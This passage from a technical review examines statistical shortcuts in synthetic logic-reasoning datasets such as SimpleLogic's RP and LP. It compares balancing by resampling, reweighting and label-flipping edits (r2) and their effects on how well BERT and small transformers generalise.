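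A dataset balanced by backward depth can therefore match this problem with a provable one that takes three rounds of forward chaining. When Vompa and Tammet balanced RP this way, as was usual after Zhang and colleagues, most unprovable problems had very shallow forward depths. A model could then learn that a problem whose facts lead to long chains of conclusions is probably True, whether or not those chains reach the query.

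Vompa and Tammet instead balanced unprovable problems by forward depth, meaning the last round in which forward chaining proves anything new. This removes the skew but probably introduces another difference in LP. The depth of a provable query is the round in which forward chaining proves it, and the hierarchy of rules may continue well above that point, whereas the depth of an unprovable query is the round in which all derivation ends. At equal depth, provable problems will therefore tend to have more levels. LP problems with more levels have more rules in the hierarchy and fewer facts, because only the bottom level supplies facts. That would explain the positive correlation for the rule count in LP and the negative one for the fact count.

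Depth can also predict the label directly. SimpleLogic has about the same number of problems at each depth, but not the same number of True and False labels within each depth. In results that Enström and colleagues report for the RP test set, the share of False labels rises steadily:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels (per cent) | 20 | 25 | 35 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 76 |

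Answering True up to depth 3 and False from depth 4 would be correct about 69 per cent of the time. A model cannot get the depth directly from the text, as it can the number of rules, but it might learn to estimate it.

This trend may explain why the LP-trained BERT unexpectedly did better on RP problems of depth 6 than of depth 3. Its accuracy rose from 60 per cent at depth 4 to 69 per cent at depth 6, while answering False every time would have scored 60 and 76 per cent at those depths. A model that answered False more often as depth increased would show such a rise without getting better at following rules.

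Enström and colleagues saw this tendency in a BART model they had trained on LP proofs, which answered False too often on deeper problems. They think the model learned the trend from its training data. That is plausible, but they give figures by depth only for RP. For LP, they report only that 51 per cent of labels overall are False, which is compatible with a strong trend across depths or with none.

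Other generators build a proof first and then hide it among irrelevant rules. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) points out that such generators do not check which steps of the proof a solver needs. If the intended proof goes from A to B to C to D, and one of the extra rules is "A gives D", the label and the proof are both correct but a single step is enough. A solver that takes this route is reasoning soundly, but the dataset wrongly records the problem as needing three steps. A test of long chains may therefore include many short ones.

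### Is a correlation that follows from logic an artifact?

Researchers often call a cue like the word "nobody" in natural language inference an artifact, meaning an accident of how someone collected the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for deciding what counts as one. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input carries any information about the label. With two labels and features x₁, x₂ and so on that are either present or absent, this means

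p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

where y is one of the labels. They argue that tasks meant to test the understanding of language should meet this condition. The word "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and judges the whole review. If the aim is only to sort real reviews, the correlation is useful. If the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express opinions, the dataset has to be free of it.

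Their account of how artifacts arise starts from a clean collection in which half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. The person building the dataset keeps all of these, but rejects each negative review containing the word with probability r. The positive share among the reviews that remain is

1 ÷ (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the figure is 67 per cent. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring it back to 50 per cent, but makes the imbalance easier to detect and gives a model more examples to learn it from.

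Gardner and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. If a feature occurs n times and a share p̂ of those examples have a given label, the test computes

z = (p̂ − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n)

and treats a large z as evidence of an artifact. They applied a version for three labels to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and found many more suspicious words than earlier methods had. These words also affected a model fine-tuned on SNLI. When its only input was a single word, the average probability it gave to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for the least associated ones.

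Gardner and colleagues' test focuses on words, and it would find very little in SimpleLogic because the generator chooses the adjectives at random. The result changes if having a particular number of rules counts as a feature. For the RP problems with 80 rules, z is about 41, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. For those with 38 rules, it is about −0.2, which is consistent with chance. Gardner and colleagues accept that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and whether their test finds a shortcut in SimpleLogic depends on that choice.

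By this standard, the rule count is an artifact even though its connection with provability follows from logic, because a model can answer True to long problems without doing the task. The word "amazing" also has a real connection with praise, and Gardner and colleagues still want to remove that connection.

The argument against calling this correlation an artifact is that nobody distorted the data. Gardner and colleagues model a biased dataset as a departure from a clean one, but RP has no clean counterpart, since sampling uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems produces the same kind of correlation. Preventing the rule count from predicting the label requires rejecting True problems with many rules, which is the same operation that Gardner and colleagues use to represent bias. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish the artifacts of ordinary language datasets, which often come from biased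 collection or annotation, from statistical features inherent in reasoning problems.

The strict standard also causes problems when extended to combinations of features. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) notes that researchers often use "spurious correlation" without defining it clearly and consistently. It argues that if every correlation with a single word is spurious, some correlations with combinations of words must be too, because a model that can exploit single words can also exploit combinations. It also warns that too much balancing discards meaningful signal. In a logic dataset, the facts, rules and query together fully determine the label, so if no combination of features predicted the label, there would be no correct answers to learn.

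Even a single feature can be legitimate, such as the presence of the query among the facts. Gardner and colleagues similarly allow that a few strong correlations in English grammar are not artifacts, because the correct decision is nearly automatic.

Relying on the number of rules is a shortcut whatever the correlation is called, and the source of the correlation matters mainly for how to fix it. A generator can remove the link between depth and label by producing equal numbers of True and False problems at each depth. The link between rule count and label persists as long as the generator draws rules without regard to the label, so experimenters have to filter the finished problems or add others to offset it.

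## Does removing one shortcut improve generalisation?

Removing one shortcut seems to help a little. Zhang and colleagues resampled the RP data so that, for most problems, the number of rules no longer predicted the label. A new BERT-base fine-tuned on the resampled data got 68.1 per cent of LP problems at depth 6 right, compared with 57.3 per cent for the model trained on ordinary RP. Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and also found a gain, but their model trained on resampled data reached only 57.2 per cent, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' model trained on ordinary RP.

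### How to balance the number of rules

The new training set, Balanced Rule-Priority or RP_b, had to meet three requirements:

- Among problems with any given number of rules, half have the label True.
- Each number of rules is as common as it was in RP.
- The dataset is as large as RP.

The first requirement alone could easily be met by discarding surplus problems with the more common label. RP has 2,322 problems with 80 rules, of which 92.7 per cent are True and about 170 are False. Keeping the False ones and an equal number of True ones would leave 339. Problems with 38 rules are already almost evenly split, so 6,822 of the 6,860 would remain. The ratio of 38-rule problems to 80-rule problems would therefore rise from about three to one to about twenty to one. A model trained on the remaining problems might fail on long ones because its training set contained so few of them.

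To keep the proportions, Zhang and colleagues generated far more problems than they needed and selected from them. Let m be the share of the rarer label at some number of rules. Balancing can keep at most a fraction 2m of the problems there, and the most lopsided rule count limits all the others. The initial pool must therefore be larger than the finished dataset by a factor of at least

k = 1 ÷ (2m)

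where m comes from the most lopsided rule count. At 80 rules m is 0.073, so k is about 7. A pool ten times the size of RP would contain some 23,220 problems with 80 rules, including about 1,700 False ones. RP_b needs 1,161 of each label.

Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million problems, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Their 2022 preprint gives the size of RP as 560,000 problems, a tenth of that number. The published version gives the size of RP as 280,000 but keeps the figure of 5.6 million.

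They balanced only up to 80 rules. Going up to 110 would have required more than 100 times the original data, or roughly 56 million problems, and about 200 hours. By the formula above, a factor of 100 means that fewer than one problem in 200 is False at the worst rule count. Balancing several cues at once takes even more data and time.

About 90 per cent of RP problems have 80 rules or fewer. The problems in RP_b with more than 80 rules, about a tenth of the set, still carry the cue in its strongest form, so a model trained on RP_b can still answer True to the longest problems and nearly always be right.

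### Accuracy on LP before and after

The table shows percentage accuracy on LP problems for BERT-base models trained on RP and on RP_b. The original figures are from Zhang and colleagues, and the replication is by Enström and colleagues.

| Depth | Original, RP | Original, RP_b | Replication, RP | Replication, RP_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
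| 2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 96.4 |
| 4 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 83.8 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 65.6 | 72.6 |
| 6 | 57.3 | 68.1 | 50.0 | 57.2 |

Accuracy at depths 0 to 2 left almost no room for improvement. At greater depths, the gain increased with depth in both studies, reaching 10.8 percentage points in the original and 7.2 in the replication. Averaged in the same way over all depths, accuracy rose from 88.2 to 91.3 per cent in the original and from 84.7 to 87.5 per cent in the replication, a gain of about three points in each.

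Balancing the number of rules leaves most of the failure in place. At depth 6, the original RP_b model scored 94.4 per cent on new RP_b problems, 26 points more than on LP. In the replication, the difference was 37 points. If the number of rules had been the main obstacle to BERT learning the rules of logic, balancing it should have narrowed this gap more, even with a tenth of the data left unbalanced.

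### How far to trust the gain

Enström and colleagues used the same random seeds and hyperparameters as the original study but got different results, which they attribute to factors such as hardware. At depth 6, the two RP-trained models differ by 7 points on LP and the two RP_b-trained models by 11, differences as large as the effect of balancing.

The two BERT models trained on LP differed even more, solving 66.9 per cent of RP problems at depth 1 in the original study and 92.5 per cent in the replication. Yet on new problems from the LP generator, their accuracies were never more than four percentage points apart. Fine-tuning runs with similar accuracy on familiar problems can evidently differ widely on unfamiliar ones, so a single run per training set is a poor basis for measuring accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

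The gain is positive at depths 3, 4, 5 and 6 in both studies, but these eight differences amount to only two comparisons, because one fine-tuned model produces all the figures in a column and a model that does well at depth 5 will usually do well at depth 6. If balancing made no difference, both comparisons would still favour RP_b one time in four.

With about 4,000 test problems at each depth, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of 0.8 points, far too small to explain a gain of 7 or 11 points. To judge the gain, we also need to know how much scores vary from one training run to the next, which neither study reports in its main tables. Measuring this would not have taken very much computing, since Zhang and colleagues report in their preprint that they could train a model in less than two days on four graphics cards.

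Zhang and colleagues report that T5 also generalised better after they balanced the number of rules, but they give no figures for this in the paper itself, so the size of the effect is unclear. A BART model that Enström and colleagues trained to write proofs also did better on LP after training on RP_b. It is more likely than not that balancing helps, but the size of its effect at depth 6 is uncertain by several points in either direction.

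### Did BERT use the number of rules?

Comparing accuracy on RP and RP_b gives firmer evidence that the RP-trained model relied on the number of rules. A model that ignores this cue should do about equally well on both sets, unless one is harder than the other. The table gives accuracy at depth 6, in per cent.

| Training data | Original, RP test | Original, RP_b test | Replication, RP test | Replication, RP_b test |
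|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 95.9 | 89.1 |
| RP_b | 97.0 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

The RP-trained model lost 7.2 points in the original and 6.8 in the replication. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues write that only the model's reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop, because every problem in RP_b comes from the RP generator.

That conclusion is too strong, because the RP_b-trained model also lost 2.6 points of accuracy in the original and 2.8 in the replication. The number of rules was of little use to it on problems with 80 or fewer rules, and longer problems are treated the same way in both test sets. RP_b is probably just harder, because it has many more unprovable problems with long lists of rules.

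After subtracting the RP_b model's loss, the cue added an estimated 4.6 points to the RP-trained model's score at depth 6 in the original and 4.0 in the replication. The two estimates agree well, unlike the scores on LP. Both are much smaller than the 38 points that the original RP-trained model lost at this depth when tested on LP instead of RP. BERT used the number of rules, but it can't have based most of its answers on it.

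More encouragingly, the table shows that the RP_b-trained model did better than the RP-trained one even on ordinary RP problems, by 1.5 points in the original and 1.0 in the replication. One might have expected it to do slightly worse if it had learned to ignore the number of rules, which still predicts the label on that test.

### What else the resampling changed

A test of whether the cue caused the failure would ideally use a training set that differs from RP only in the cue, but RP_b differs in other ways. At 80 rules, the number of False problems rises from about 170 in RP to 1,161 in RP_b, and the number of True problems falls from about 2,150 to 1,161. The model therefore trains on nearly seven times as many problems in which forward chaining must run to the end without deriving the query. This alone might improve generalisation, whether or not the cue caused the original failure.

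In LP, too, problems with many rules are more likely to be True, so a model that stops using this cue may lose some accuracy there. Accuracy on LP went up anyway, so the model may have become better at the logic, or it may have learned another cue that also works on LP.

Balancing also makes other cues more useful. Suppose a model knows the number of rules r and the number of facts f. The odds that the label is True are

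odds(True | r, f) = odds(True | r) × Pr(f | True, r) ÷ Pr(f | False, r)

Balancing sets the first factor on the right to 1 and leaves the remaining ratio unchanged, provided the problems to keep are chosen at random within each label and rule count. At 80 rules, the first factor in RP is 92.7 ÷ 7.3, or about 12.7. If having very few facts were ten times as common among the False problems with 80 rules as among the True ones, the odds of True for such a problem in RP would be 12.7 ÷ 10, so True would still be the better guess. In RP_b the odds would be 1 to 10, and a model that answered False would be right 91 per cent of the time. The factor of ten is invented, but very few facts are more common among False problems, since more facts make a query easier to prove.

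Something similar should happen with the number of predicates. RP allows up to four rules per predicate whatever the size of the problem, so before any selection by depth, a large problem is about as likely to be True as a small one. But among problems with the same number of rules, those with more predicates have fewer rules for each and so are less likely to be True. In RP_b, problems with 30 predicates should be mostly False at every rule count up to 80, because smaller problems with the same number of rules have more rules per predicate. A model could exploit this by combining the length of the problem with the number of different adjectives in it. This is an inference from the sampling procedure. Zhang and colleagues show that RP_b keeps the distribution of rule counts, but they report no such check for facts, predicates or branching factor.

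Vompa and Tammet describe a side effect of this kind in their own data. They discarded problems until each depth was equally common, and the remaining problems tended to have close to the maximum number of rules, well above the average their generator produced.

Checking several cues after filtering is not difficult. *RobustLR* (2022), a dataset for testing whether models respond correctly to small logical changes in a problem, plots the label against seven counts, including rules, facts, negated facts and rules containing "and" or "or". After filtering, none showed a significant bias. Each plot covers only one count, so the plots would miss a cue that combines counts, such as rules per predicate. The accompanying text also says only that the filtering removed "some" of the count-based features. Still, RP_b has no negation and no "or", so three such plots, for rules, facts and rules containing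 "and", would have shown whether balancing one of these counts had unbalanced another.

One experiment could separate the effect of the cue from the effect of extra practice. It would add an equally strong artificial cue to the RP_b problems, such as a meaningless sentence that appears more often in True problems. If accuracy on LP then dropped to the level of the RP-trained model, that would show that the cue caused the difference. If accuracy didn't drop, the improvement would be due to the better mix of problems.

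### Formulas with longer right-hand sides

In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) changed one property of a dataset and kept nearly everything else the same. Their networks read a formula and write values for its variables that make it true. For "not a, and (b or c)", a correct answer is that a is false and b is true. The network may omit c because its value then makes no difference.

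The formulas came from a collection of one million that Hahn and colleagues published in 2021. They have up to five variables and use "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "if and only if". Each operator comes before the parts it connects, so the example becomes "and, not a, or b c". This order makes brackets unnecessary, but a reader has to work out where the first part ends and the second begins.

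In the original dataset, right-hand parts, or subtrees, were usually longer than left-hand ones, averaging 5.5 symbols against 2.7. All the operators that connect two parts are symmetrical ("a or b" means the same as "b or a"), so Langedijk and colleagues could swap the two sides of a randomly chosen half of the subtrees without changing which answers were correct. Afterwards, both sides averaged 4.05 symbols. They removed no formulas, and each formula kept its length, variables and operators.

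The table shows the networks' accuracy in per cent. "Mirrored" formulas are the original ones with the left and right sides swapped throughout. The longer formulas come from the original generator, so they are also heavier on the right. The networks are transformers that use one of two position encodings. One numbers the symbols from left to right, and the other records each symbol's place in the formula's structure.

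| Network and training data | Original formulas | Mirrored | Balanced | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right positions, original data | 94.5 | 56.6 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Structural positions, original data | 93.7 | 68.5 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| Left-to-right positions, balanced data | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 67.9 |

The standard network trained on the original data reached 56.6 per cent accuracy on mirrored formulas. This is little better than chance, because randomly chosen variable values satisfy a formula about half the time. Balancing the training data raised accuracy on mirrored formulas to 94.6 per cent without reducing it on the original formulas.

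This effect is too large to be an accident of one training run. Langedijk and colleagues report that the same kind of network scored 94.1 per cent on balanced formulas in their main experiments, which average over at least two seeds. That is half a point from the figure in the table.

Balancing did lower accuracy on the longer formulas, from 73.7 to 67.9 per cent. The network trained on the original data had an advantage there because the longer formulas are skewed in the same direction as its training set. On this test alone, balancing would have looked harmful.

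The lopsided formulas are not a shortcut in quite the same sense as the number of rules, because the length of a subtree does not indicate which values satisfy the formula. The network more likely failed because it had rarely seen a long left-hand part and had not learned to find where one ends. Swapping the sides gave it that practice. The study is therefore strong evidence that the make-up of the training data can decide whether a network generalises, but weaker evidence that a shortcut stops it from learning the logic.

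These networks were also very different from BERT. The largest had about 1.8 million parameters, roughly a sixtieth of BERT-base, and Langedijk and colleagues trained them from scratch on this task alone. A network pretrained on billions of words, with long and short phrases in every position, might depend less on which side of a formula is longer.

Training on balanced data did not give the networks a general understanding of the operators. Langedijk and colleagues made seven more training sets, each missing one combination of symbols, and tested the networks on formulas containing that combination. For some combinations, they rewrote the affected formulas in an equivalent form. For example, "not (a and b)" became "not a, or not b", so the training data still included formulas with that meaning.

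Transformers handled four of the seven gaps well. They could apply "not" to the variable b, and could apply "and" to an "exclusive or", without having seen either combination in training. They failed when the missing combination was "not" in front of "and", "or" or "exclusive or". Asked to satisfy "not (e and b)", the standard transformer answered that both e and b are true, which satisfies the formula without the "not". A further test confirmed that it often ignored the "not" in these cases. *Logic Satisfiability as a Probe for Inductive Biases in Neural Networks* describes the same failure and appears to report the same experiments, so it should not count as separate evidence.

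Two other types of network, one built around the formula's structure and one that reads it symbol by symbol, could solve the simplest cases of "not" before "and" or "exclusive or". No network trained without examples of "not" before "or" could solve "not (a or b)", whose only solution is that a and b are both false. Networks trained on all the combinations scored at least 97.5 per cent on a set of short formulas built around these patterns, so the patterns are not too hard to learn.

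## Can all the shortcuts be removed?

Removing all the shortcuts is probably impossible, but many can be weakened at once with much less computation than Zhang and colleagues expected. They argue that removing several cues together is computationally infeasible, and their calculation is correct for their method, which generates random problems and discards the surplus. Vompa and Tammet use less computation by editing each problem so that its label flips while its counts stay almost the same. Training on these edited problems made small models more accurate on LP, but the improvement was reliable only when the models also trained on written-out reasoning.

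### The cost of discarding problems

To balance the number of rules up to 80, Zhang and colleagues needed ten times as many problems as they kept. The same calculation works for any cue or combination of cues. If a proportion p of the problems with some value of a cue, such as 15 facts, are True, balancing can keep only twice the share of the rarer label, so the sample has to be larger by a factor of

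k = 1 ÷ (2 × min(p, 1 − p))

When p is 0.5, k is 1 and there is nothing to discard. As p approaches 0 or 1, k grows without limit.

Zhang and colleagues estimated k for RP problems with 15 facts, then narrowed the selection by branching factor and by number of rules.

| RP problems with | Proportion True | k from the formula | k as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
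| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The small difference in the first row is probably due to rounding. In the last row, only about one problem in 111 is False.

Zhang and colleagues describe this growth as roughly exponential. Three figures for one chain of selections can't establish that, but the upward trend is hard to dispute, because on average an extra cue can only make the label easier to predict. They also point out that the figures are lower bounds, because each covers a single combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided.

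A factor of 55.6 would be manageable. A dataset of 280,000 would require generating about 15.6 million problems, which would take 56 hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues report for their 40-core processor. The worst combinations are the obstacle, and for some of them no sample is large enough. If a problem has 20 predicates and 20 facts, for example, every predicate is a fact, so every query is True.

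Zhang and colleagues add that cues can be combined endlessly. For example, the branching factor and the number of rules are both cues, so any function of the two may also be one. Some cues may be too complex to construct by hand, and experimenters can't filter for a cue that nobody has thought of.

This argument can't be refuted if it is taken literally, because forward chaining is itself a pattern that predicts the label. But it would be enough for an experimenter to have a dataset in which no cue is both useful and easier to learn than the rules.

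### What the calculation assumes

Much of the extra data is needed because every value of the cue must stay as common as it was. Without that requirement, the sample size needed depends on the average imbalance instead of the worst one. For example, discarding the surplus from the 9,182 RP problems with either 38 or 80 rules leaves 7,161, so the sample would need to be only 1.3 times as large, compared with about 7 times when 80-rule problems must stay as common as they were. However, the resulting sample would have a shortage of long problems.

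The calculation also assumes that the only way to get a rare problem is to generate problems at random until one appears. A generator could instead build False problems with 80 rules directly. The formula therefore gives how much work one method takes, but doesn't rule out a better method.

A better method exists for a simpler task. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), each problem is a network of points joined by one-way links, and the model has to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. This is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof when every rule has one condition. Randomly generated networks seldom require a search of more than one or two steps. A second generator builds networks that require a search of a chosen length and arranges them so that simple heuristics do not help.

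A six-layer transformer trained from scratch on 883 million of these purpose-built problems was almost perfect on new ones and on problems from two other generators. The same network trained on random problems did poorly on longer searches, even at lengths that occurred in its training data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* presents this as a qualification of Zhang and colleagues' result. It concludes that transformers are very sensitive to the training distribution, but can learn to search if the distribution makes heuristics useless.

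The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing heuristics, because the purpose-built data also contained far more long searches. The task is also easier than SimpleLogic in one important respect, because the goal is always reachable and the model never has to establish that something is unprovable. Even so, the result shows that a carefully designed generator can succeed where random sampling fails.

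### Editing a problem to flip its label

Vompa and Tammet's method, r2, takes a problem and makes a nearly identical one with the opposite label. In the earlier example, the facts B and C and the rule "B and C give F" prove the query F. Replacing that rule with "A and C give F" makes F unprovable, because nothing proves A. The new problem still has three rules and two facts, its branching factor is still 2.0, and F still appears once as a conclusion, so none of these statistics can distinguish the two problems.

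Most RP problems need more work, because a query often has several proofs. To turn a True problem into a False one, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Remove a rule or a fact, choosing the removal that leaves the longest chains of reasoning in the rest of the problem.
2. After removing a rule, usually (with a probability of 80 per cent) add another with the same conclusion but different conditions, which take many steps to derive and do not restore the proof.
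3. After removing a fact, usually (90 per cent) add a different fact, again chosen to keep the chains long.
4. Repeat until the query is unprovable, up to 100 times.

The other direction is simpler. The procedure adds one rule that completes a proof of the query, choosing the rule's conditions to give the proof the right depth. It then removes an existing rule that also has the query as its conclusion. For LP problems, one replacement is usually enough in both directions. When no single removal makes a True query unprovable, the procedure picks a different query.

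Discarding random problems takes more work with every cue added to the list, as Zhang and colleagues calculated, but using pairs of this kind does not. If the two members of every pair matched exactly on some set of counts, then exactly half of the problems with any given combination of those counts would be True. This would hold for three counts or for thirty, and the dataset would only double in size.

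Vompa and Tammet produced about 10.5 million edited problems in roughly 12 hours on 20 processor cores, making a fresh set of edits for each of 15 passes through 700,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues used 20 hours on 40 cores to balance a single count in a much smaller dataset. The comparison is rough because the programs and hardware differ, but computing time is clearly no longer the main obstacle.

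### How much of each cue remains

In practice the pairs match only approximately. The table shows how strongly several cues correlate with the label in RP and LP. The "edited" column covers only the new problems, and the "combined" columns cover both the original and new problems.

| Cue | RP, original | RP, edited | RP, combined | LP, original | LP, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
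| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 | −0.068 | −0.026 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.003 |

The correlation between the number of rules and the label almost disappears in both datasets. The strongest cue in the original RP data is the number of rules that conclude the query. RP_b was not designed to balance this cue, but the share of the label's variation that a straight-line relationship with it accounts for (the square of the correlation) still falls from 24 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

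Some of the remaining shortcuts are legitimate. If a query is not a fact and no rule concludes it, it must be False, and using this is sound reasoning. The ratio of rules to facts is a less desirable shortcut, and it remains because r2 hardly reduces its correlation in RP.

The negative numbers in the "edited" column follow from the design. If a problem with many rules is usually True, its edited partner has about as many rules and is usually False. The two correlations cancel in the combined data, but only for a model that treats both kinds of problem alike. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a transformer might learn to recognise edited problems, then treat many rules as a sign of True in the originals and of False in the edited ones. Edited problems could well be recognisable, because the replacement rules have conditions that take unusually many steps to derive. A table of correlations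 with single cues would not reveal this strategy.

### Why close pairs make counting difficult

Vompa and Tammet give a mathematical reason why pairs should discourage a model from relying on counts. Let φ be the list of a problem's counts, and consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. With w for the list of weights, its score is w · φ. For a pair of problems with opposite labels, let Δφ be the difference between their counts. To separate their scores by at least a margin ε, the classifier needs

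|w · Δφ| ≥ ε

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most the length of w times the length of Δφ. The weights must therefore satisfy

‖w‖ ≥ ε ÷ ‖Δφ‖

If the difference between the counts becomes ten times smaller, the minimum length of w becomes ten times larger. If the counts are identical, no weights will work.

Large weights are hard to maintain under weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They also generalise badly, because a small, irrelevant change in the counts of a new problem would change the score a lot. Training on close pairs should therefore favour a feature that differs more clearly within each pair, such as whether a chain of rules reaches the query.

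The inequality applies only to a linear classifier whose only inputs are the counts. A transformer can combine counts in other ways and amplify small differences over several layers. The argument makes it plausible that r2 will discourage a network from using simple cues, but experiments are needed to show whether the network learns the rules instead.

### Testing the pairs

In the main experiment, Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer Llama-style transformers from scratch on RP and tested them on LP. They switched four components on and off in every combination, which gave 16 models for each way of answering. The components included r2, the feed-forward stage of each layer, and a change that allowed every position in the problem to use information from every other, as in BERT. In Llama, each position can normally use information only from earlier ones.

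The fourth component, the corrective objective, adds practice in writing out proofs. After each problem, the training text contains the bare answer and then a forward-chaining trace that lists the steps. The model learns to produce both with the same parameters, but a mask prevents it from using either one to produce the other, so it can't copy the direct answer from the trace. In the tests below, the model gives only the direct answer.

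This arrangement is nearly equivalent to mixing training examples that contain only the answer with others that contain only the trace. The two versions scored 85.7 and 85.3 per cent on LP, so the benefit doesn't depend on putting the answer and the trace in one text.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without r2, on problems with up to 30 predicates and a depth of up to 6.

| Training and other components | LP, without r2 | LP, with r2 | RP, without r2 | RP, with r2 |
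|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and traces | 66.3 | 77.7 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| … with two-way attention | 81.0 | 85.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| … with feed-forward stage | 64.1 | 71.2 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| … with both | 81.4 | 86.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Answers only | 56.8 | 58.2 | 87.9 | 55.7 |
| … with two-way attention | 56.8 | 65.6 | 89.2 | 83.3 |
| … with feed-forward stage | 56.8 | 54.2 | 87.6 | 53.9 |
| … with both | 62.3 | 52.4 | 91.8 | 53.6 |

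When the models also trained on traces, r2 raised accuracy on LP in all four comparisons, by an average of 7.1 points (standard deviation 3.0). Without traces, the average change was −0.6 points (standard deviation 7.8). The corrective objective had a larger effect than r2, adding 18.9 points on average.

Three of the four models trained with r2 but without traces learned almost nothing, scoring between 53 and 56 per cent on new RP problems, the kind they had trained on. Because these models had nothing to generalise, the figure of −0.6 is not evidence that removing cues does nothing for generalisation. The fourth model did learn its training task, scoring 83.3 per cent on RP, and it gained 8.8 points on LP.

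Vompa and Tammet think the models trained on answers alone had relied on spurious correlations to reduce their training error, and that removing those correlations left no usable signal. The scores without r2 fit this explanation, since those models got about 90% of RP problems right but did little better than chance on LP. Close pairs may also just slow learning, and other training settings might have worked. The table has one run per configuration, and near-chance scores on the training task may partly reflect bad luck at the start of a run.

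The gain from r2 might also come from the extra training data, since r2 doubles the amount. To check this, Vompa and Tammet trained models on half the original problems plus one edited partner for each, which kept the total the same. All the models used traces and two-way attention, with three random seeds. Accuracy on LP averaged 76.9 per cent without r2, 85.1 per cent with r2 at the original data size and 85.2 per cent with r2 at the doubled size. The extra data therefore explains practically none of the gain.

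The 8.2-point gain in the matched comparison has a standard deviation of 6.4 across only three seeds, so it is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. However, scores varied much less with r2. Their standard deviation was 5.8 points without it and 1.2 with the matched data. This consistency is useful in itself, since fine-tuned BERT models with similar scores on familiar problems could differ widely on unfamiliar ones.

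These percentages are not comparable with BERT's. Vompa and Tammet measure the depth of unprovable problems differently, which changes the mix of problems in their tests. Without the feed-forward stage, their models have only about 2.2 million parameters. The models are not pretrained, and they receive markers identifying each symbol as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, so they have less parsing to learn. Nobody in these studies has tried r2 on a pretrained BERT, which would allow a direct comparison with RP_b.

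Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that r2 is difficult to implement, makes training less likely to converge, and leaves some correlation between provability and more complex properties of the rules. They also warn against carelessly extending the results to real-world tasks. One reason for caution is that r2 needs a solver to confirm that an edit has flipped the label, and no such solver exists for most questions in ordinary language.

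### Reweighting thousands of words

Researchers working on ordinary language had already tried to remove many cues at once. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, kept the existing examples but changed how much each one counted in training. They looked for weights that would make every common word equally associated with every label. Their data included the inference datasets SNLI and QNLI, as well as QQP, in which a model decides whether two questions are duplicates.

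The table gives the average gap between each label's actual share and the share it should have. The figures for word pairs come from 200 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Gap for words, before → after | Gap for word pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

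Reweighting made single words less informative in all three datasets, but it made pairs of neighbouring words more informative. In a fourth dataset, MNLI, which already had little imbalance, reweighting made even single words more informative.

The word "nobody" suggests why, since in the SNLI training set it appears in 2,368 examples labelled contradiction and 13 with another label. If this were the only word to balance, reweighting would have to give the 13 exceptions two-thirds of the total weight of the examples containing it, so each exception would count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. Any phrase in one of those exceptions would then be strongly tied to its label. Discarding examples instead would leave at most the 13 exceptions and six or seven contradictions.

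Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT but larger, on the reweighted data. They compared its accuracy on test examples with the usual label for one of their words and on examples with an unusual label. For SNLI and QQP, the models were still more accurate on the usual labels, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 80,000 trials. The evidence of bias was weaker than before reweighting. However, Serrano and colleagues report it mainly as p-values, which depend on the number of test examples as well as the size of the accuracy gap, so their results don't show how much of the bias reweighting removed.

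They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias. The success of r2 is compatible with this because r2 creates new examples. Thirteen exceptions have limited variety no matter how heavily they are weighted, but edits can supply a new counterexample for every problem in the dataset.

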